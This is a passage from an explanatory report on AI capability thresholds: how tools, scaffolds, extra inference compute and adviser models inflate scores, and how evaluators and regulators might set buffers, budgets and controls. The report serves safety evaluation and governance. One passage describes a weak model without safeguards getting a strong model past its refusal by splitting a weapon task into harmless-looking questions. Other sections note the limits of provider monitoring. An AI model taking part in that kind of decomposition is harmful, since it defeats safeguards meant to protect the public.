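4. Divide C′ by C.

Suppose that models without tools score 30% on some test after 10²⁴ training operations, 45% after 10²⁵ and 60% after 10²⁶. (These numbers are invented.) If Python raises the smallest model's score from 30% to 45%, its compute-equivalent gain is 10. On a straight line like this one,

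gain = 10^(u/s),

where u is the uplift in points and s is the number of points that each tenfold increase in compute adds, here 15. An uplift of 5 points would be worth a factor of about 2, and an uplift of 30 points a factor of 100. With Python, the smallest model would do as well on this test as a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, although its training compute would still be 10²⁴.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and took their data from other papers. Their estimates are now mainly of historical interest:

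| Addition | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer's tools | Arithmetic, facts and dates | Over 20 | Fine-tuning, 0.1% of training compute |
| WebGPT's training in web browsing | Long answers to questions | About 13 | Fine-tuning, 0.01% of training compute |
| Chain of thought | Several | Over 9 | Up to 10 times the inference compute |
| LATS, a scaffold that searches over possible actions | Short programming tasks | Over 10 | About 80 times the inference compute |

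Most of these figures are lower bounds, because the researchers often knew only that a small model with the addition had beaten a certain larger model without it. The gains also varied by task. Toolformer's translator, for example, didn't significantly improve translation. The WebGPT figure comes from training the model on eight times as many browsing demonstrations, so it doesn't measure what access to a browser adds.

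The method can produce absurdly large numbers when extra training compute barely raises the score. If each tenfold increase in compute added only 5 points on the invented test, the same 15-point uplift from Python would count as a factor of 1,000. Davidson and colleagues estimated a factor of 1,200,000 for a model that had trained on scientific papers and chose its answers by majority vote. They found some of these estimates implausible and suspected that the straight line was a poor fit.

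A more serious problem for capability thresholds is that the gain has no meaningful value if no bare model can do the task. A model that can't run commands can't break into a network, however long its developer trains it. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no estimate for many scaffolds and suggested comparing scaffolds with each other instead. They also expected diminishing returns, so two tools that each have a gain of 10 would probably have a combined gain of less than 100.

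Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the method in 2025 to a change in the models themselves. It estimated the gain from OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, over the ordinary model GPT-4o at about 9 on GPQA-Diamond. For Anthropic's models, the central estimate was about 10, with a range of 1 to 100. Reasoning training and longer thinking seemed to contribute about equally. Longer thinking uses inference compute, which the laws' thresholds don't count.

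### Leaving a margin for later tools

Davidson and colleagues recommend testing a model with the best tools and scaffolds available and treating the result as a lower bound. To allow for tools that nobody has built yet, they suggest a *safety buffer*, which means starting protective measures at a capability level below the dangerous one. In its simplest form,

trigger = dangerous level − expected gain before the next test.

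If a score of 60% would be dangerous and evaluators expect new scaffolds to add 8 points before the next test, safeguards would start at 52%. But the expected gain is an average. If there is a one-in-ten chance of a 20-point gain, a company that wants to cover that case has to start safeguards at 40%, and will then apply them to many models that would never have become dangerous.

METR (2024) tried to find out how large a margin evaluators need. On 195 tasks such as fixing servers and answering research questions, GPT-4 solved 5% before OpenAI fine-tuned it and 30% afterwards. METR then spent considerable effort on better prompts, more tools and a second model that picked the best of eight possible actions. This raised the score to 38%, a difference that was not statistically significant. METR took this result as tentative evidence that nobody could easily make a competently fine-tuned model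 much more capable, though it still expected substantial room for improvement.

Later results show that a margin of 8 points could be far too small. On the public ARC-AGI-3 games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 13% and 95%, depending on the scaffold. Covering that gain would require a margin of 82 points, which would put almost any model over almost any threshold.

Forecasts don't yet offer a better basis for the margin. In *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to extend the 2023 estimates into a trend and concluded that there wasn't enough data. They recommended measuring gains directly on tests relevant to dangerous capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 25% for how it allows for later improvements. The framework mentioned a safety buffer but didn't explain which improvements or forecasts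 the buffer was based on.

A regulator could apply a margin to training compute instead. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) suggests a buffer of roughly a factor of ten, so a regulator worried about models trained with 10²⁶ operations would set the threshold near 10²⁵. It argues that later improvements are unlikely to let a model skip several generations of training. This seems reasonable for general ability, but a threshold may concern one dangerous task, and several of the 2023 estimates for particular tasks exceeded a factor of ten.

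The formula also assumes that there will be a next test and that the company can act on the result. If a company has released a model's weights, or a thief has taken them, other people can keep adding better tools for years, and the company can't impose new safeguards. A company that keeps the weights private can use a smaller margin because, as Davidson and colleagues point out, it can monitor how customers use the model and block a dangerous enhancement when one appears.

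### Gains from outside the model

A broader proposal came in June 2026 from researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that rules centred on the model work less well as more progress comes from elsewhere. They divide these *non-model gains* into three main kinds:

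- Inference gain comes from spending more computation on each answer. With one such method, an open model with 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.
- Systems gain comes from tools, scaffolds, elaborate prompts and fine-tuning for a narrow purpose. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a model a code browser and a debugger, is one of their examples.
- Asset gain comes from combining the model with something that its developer doesn't have, such as classified data on software flaws or specialised military hardware.

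Goemans and colleagues claim that testing before release becomes less adequate as the gains from tools and scaffolds grow. Developers would have to pay for very long runs and many scaffold experiments, and they still couldn't anticipate everything that outsiders would build. Once someone publishes how to build a good scaffold, others can copy it freely. Goemans and colleagues also expect complicated scaffolds to help better models more, which would make the problem worse over time. The tests of coding agents only partly support this expectation, because the advantage of a complicated scaffold grew with stronger models on open-ended tasks but mostly shrank on bug fixing.

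Their evidence on asset gain is weaker. They cite Davidson and colleagues for the claim that specialised data can help as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute. This probably refers to a 1,700-fold estimate for the model trained on scientific papers, which came from the same doubtful straight line. A direct comparison with a larger model supported only a factor above 67. Gains from scientific papers are also a poor guide to gains from government secrets. The researchers acknowledge that outsiders can hardly estimate this gain.

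### What a person could do with a given budget

Goemans and colleagues propose that evaluators ask what an actor with given resources could elicit from a model in a given time, instead of the broader question of what the model is capable of. Evaluators would have to specify the actor, but they could stop testing without finding the model's absolute limit.

In a 2024 policy, the AI company Magic gave the example of a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer-science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of compute, who would have a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (James Zhang, 2026) quotes this as one of the more detailed descriptions in twelve companies' policies. Other policies refer to a "well-resourced" actor without specifying how much money the actor has.

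James Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. The money tiers have boundaries at $1,000, $50,000, $1 million and $10 million, and the time tiers at a day, a week, a month and six months. The money boundaries come partly from a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. There is much less data on expensive operations.

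Testers can use a budget to decide how many attempts a test should allow. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs against the UK's Zero Energy network had a median cost of $168. At that price, $1,000 pays for five runs and $50,000 pays for 297. A tester could therefore learn little from five failures about what an attacker with $50,000 could do.

If a threshold uses a budget in dollars, a model could cross it without any change to its weights or scaffold, because inference gets cheaper. If the price of a run halves, the same budget buys twice as many runs. That is the right result if the threshold is meant to measure what people can do, but it means a company can't treat a result below the threshold as permanent. A budget in tokens would be more stable but less informative about who could afford the attack.

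### Testing after release and duties for system builders

Goemans and colleagues want developers to reassess released models when new techniques appear. To find scaffolds that raise scores sharply, developers could watch GitHub, social media, and public leaderboards such as those for GAIA and SWE-bench. They could also exchange information about misuse with other organizations. The researchers think forecasting is most promising for gains from more inference compute, where scores may follow a curve as compute increases, and harder for gains from new scaffolds.

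Public leaderboards would not reveal a scaffold that someone keeps secret. Goemans and colleagues also mention that monitoring by cloud companies might detect unusually heavy use of inference compute, but doubt that misuse would always stand out. Customers also have a legitimate interest in privacy.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) used the documentation of four large AI model providers to examine the readiness of twenty methods for monitoring, verifying or controlling the use of models. Some commercial technology already existed for fifteen of them. For example, all four providers count the tokens in each request, so they could tell when a customer exceeded a token budget. But none of the twenty methods was adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers also escapes any check that depends on the provider.

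Goemans and colleagues would also give some responsibility to companies that build systems on other companies' models, when the system is much more capable than the model. For example, a company that sells a general-purpose agent of this kind could evaluate it and add safeguards, as model developers do. Current law requires little of this from a company that only adds a scaffold.

These companies are hard to identify. If a rule applied only after a large gain, someone would have to measure the gain first, and a company that never tested its agent would not find out that the rule applied. Nine of the paper's eleven authors work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if other companies took on part of the burden. But they say developers should still assess their models with standard scaffolds and extra inference compute, and tell system builders what those tests covered.

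### Whether the model still sets the limit

Goemans and colleagues discuss the objection that scaffolds and inference compute don't change the risk much because the underlying model still limits what they can achieve. Big Sleep and other well-known examples used models at or near the frontier. If that is typical, controlling the best models would also control the most dangerous systems.

Some measurements are consistent with this. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) estimated that, after adjusting for benchmark difficulty, the effects of different models spanned a range 5.2 times as wide as the effects of different scaffolds. Bulut likewise found that the model mattered far more than the scaffold on two coding leaderboards. Like the earlier comparisons, both results depend on which models and scaffolds the data includes. The Harbor analysis also had no term for how well a scaffold suits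 a particular model. Bulut's data came from teams that chose their own combinations of model and scaffold, so the results don't establish cause and effect.

Goemans and colleagues reply that non-model gains increase the number of people who can do something dangerous, even if the best models still set the upper limit. They want to add to rules about models rather than replace them.

A scaffold may never turn a small model into the best hacker in the world, but it may let thousands of people do what previously required a frontier model. Which matters more depends on the harm. If defenders can cope with ordinary attacks and fear only new kinds, what the best model can do matters more. But if a modest ability becomes dangerous once many people have it, a threshold based only on the best models will miss the danger.

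### Four ways to apply one threshold

The proposals leave four main candidates for the condition in which a threshold should apply. Suppose a company needs extra safeguards for any model that solves 50% of a set of exploit-building tasks. One invented model could get these results:

| How testers run the model | Tasks solved | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Bare | 20% | No |
| In a standard scaffold with Python and a command line | 45% | No |
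| In the best setup found for $50,000 in a month | 65% | Yes |
| In the company's product, with its safeguards | 15% | No |

Testing the bare model takes few resources, and the result stays valid when someone invents a new scaffold. It also makes clear that the developer is responsible for the result. But the test leaves out running the exploit, which a bare model can't do. A fixed safety buffer can't reliably compensate, because tools raise different models' scores by very different amounts and can reverse the order of two models. A buffer of 30 points would be enough to flag this model, but it would be too wide for some models and too narrow for others.

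A standard scaffold gives every model the same chance to act. Bulut recommends running each new model in a reference scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent, and running a few strong models in each new scaffold. The results might also help predict scores for untried combinations. When the data already covered both the model and the scaffold in other pairings, adding their separate effects predicted a new pair's score to within 4 to 7 points. That accuracy is useful for an average score on coding tasks, but it wouldn't show whether a new pair could do a particular dangerous task.

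Someone would also need to maintain the standard. A scaffold from 2024 would now understate what most models can do. If a regulator updates the scaffold, old and new scores can't be compared unless testers rerun the older models. The scaffold must also leave the important decisions to the model, as Zhang and colleagues showed.

The best result within a budget comes closest to measuring what matters for misuse, and it is the only one of the four that catches the invented model. It is also the most expensive to measure, especially if the budget is $1 million. Two honest teams could spend the same amount on different ideas and get different results, so the rule has to specify the testers' skills, the tools they may use and the amount they may spend.

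Testing the deployed system is suitable for a customer who wants to know what the product will do, but not for deciding whether a model needs safeguards, because the product's safeguards have already lowered the score. The result also does not measure what someone could do with the model after stealing its weights or connecting it to a different scaffold through the API.

Release conditions do affect how much harm a capability causes, however. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, would include them by basing thresholds for misuse on expected harm. For each type of attack, they calculate

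expected harm = N × P × h,

where N is the number of attempts per year, P is the chance of success and h is the harm from each success. They then multiply the harm due to AI by a factor for the way the company releases the model. The factor is 1 for a public API, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights.

Suppose there are 10,000 attempts a year and each success causes $1 million of harm. If a new scaffold raises the chance of success from 2% to 3%, it adds $100 million of expected harm through a public API, or $10 million through restricted access with a factor of 0.1. The scaffold matters only through its effect on the chance of success or the number of attempts, so nobody has to decide whether the improvement belongs to the model. But the formula needs numbers that are hard to get. Anterola and colleagues describe their values for cyberattacks as illustrative and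 found too little evidence to set any figure for biology.

### When the tool is a stronger model

Any threshold that covers a model "with whatever it can call" has a basic problem, because the model can call a better model. A very weak model could send each question to a frontier model, copy the answer, and score about as well as the frontier model. Every other model that could make one call would score about the same, so the threshold would no longer distinguish between them.

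Companies already sell a milder version of this arrangement. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes a tool that lets a smaller model, Sonnet or Haiku, consult Opus when it gets stuck. Opus sees the work so far and typically writes a plan of 400 to 700 tokens, but it doesn't call tools or write the final answer. On the web-search test BrowseComp, Haiku 4.5 scored 19.7% alone and 41.2% with Opus 4.6 as its advisor.

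If a threshold were set at 40%, Haiku would cross it only with the adviser. Haiku still did the searching and determined when to call the adviser, so the score partly reflects Haiku's own work. But concluding that Haiku itself needs the safeguards of a much stronger model would be misleading, because anyone who can use the adviser can already use Opus.

The four candidates handle this case differently. A bare test excludes the adviser, and a standard scaffold excludes it unless someone puts it on the list of tools. A test of the deployed system should include the adviser if customers get it, because they are buying the model and adviser together. Under the budget rule, an attacker with $50,000 can easily afford calls to a frontier model, so every weak model will pass unless the rule excludes such calls.

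Banning all other models from the test would be too strict, because many scaffolds use several copies of one model, and some tools contain small models that rank search results or read images. Testers need a way to tell whether a tool supports the model or replaces it.

### The same tools with a weaker model or none

One way to find out how much the model itself contributes to a score is to keep the tools, scaffold and budget the same and replace the model. Testers could use a much weaker model, or a simple script that sends the task to the tool and submits whatever comes back. Anthropic recommends that its customers make a related comparison between Sonnet alone, Sonnet with Opus as adviser, and Opus alone. The following scores are invented.

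| Tasks solved | With Python | With Python and a strong adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Model under test | 45% | 82% |
| Much weaker model | 10% | 80% |
| Script with no model | 0% | 78% |

With Python, the tested model beats the weaker one by 35 points, and the script scores zero because it can't write programs. With the adviser, the tested model leads the weaker one by only 2 points and the script does almost as well, so the 82% score is mainly evidence about the adviser. If the weaker model or the script also crosses the threshold, testers shouldn't treat the tested model's crossing as evidence that it is dangerous.

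The same control would reveal other kinds of help. A script that submits a benchmark question to a search engine and copies the first answer will score well if the answers have leaked. The weakest of AISLE's small models served as such a control, because its success with the isolated FreeBSD function suggested that the result depended mostly on the function having been picked out beforehand.

A poor result from the control is harder to interpret, because a weak model may understand the task but be unable to produce output in the required format, as Zhang and colleagues saw in their test on trade records. The tested model's lead would then look like skill at the dangerous task, when it might only reflect better formatting. Testers can check for this by reading the weak model's transcripts or by letting the scaffold handle the format for both models.

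The size of the lead also depends on which weak model they choose, since a tool may help one model and hinder another. *MedicalHarness* (2026) runs every model in every scaffold several times, then divides the variation in scores among the model, the scaffold, their interaction and differences between repeated runs. A control with one weak model and one set of tools can't separate these. *MedicalHarness* counts the interaction as part of the scaffold's share, but someone asking what a model can do with good tools could just as reasonably credit it to the model.

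A small lead can also hide real ability. If both models can solve every task, the difference is zero, even if the tested model could solve much harder ones. Two models may also together do something that neither would do alone. A strong model might refuse to build a weapon but answer a series of harmless-looking questions, while a weak model without safeguards chooses the questions and combines the answers. A control that uses an equally willing weak model would score just as well, and testers would wrongly dismiss the result. They would need another control that gives the strong model the whole task directly.

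A high score from the control does not mean that the system is safe. If a script with no model can build exploits by calling a tool, anyone with access to that tool can do the same. The score only shows that the threshold should apply to the tool. Applying it there works if the tool is another frontier model with its own developer and safeguards, but it could leave nobody responsible for a dangerous scaffold that works with any cheap model.

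An extension of the control would be to count only what a model adds to the tools people already have. This would solve the adviser problem, because a weak model adds almost nothing for someone who can already use Opus. But if the baseline is updated with every release, each new model may add too little to cross the threshold, even as the total danger grows. A fixed baseline, such as the tools of 2021 in OpenAI's biology threshold, avoids this. Over time, however, a fixed baseline falls further behind what people can do without the new model, so the model may cross the threshold for help that is already available elsewhere.
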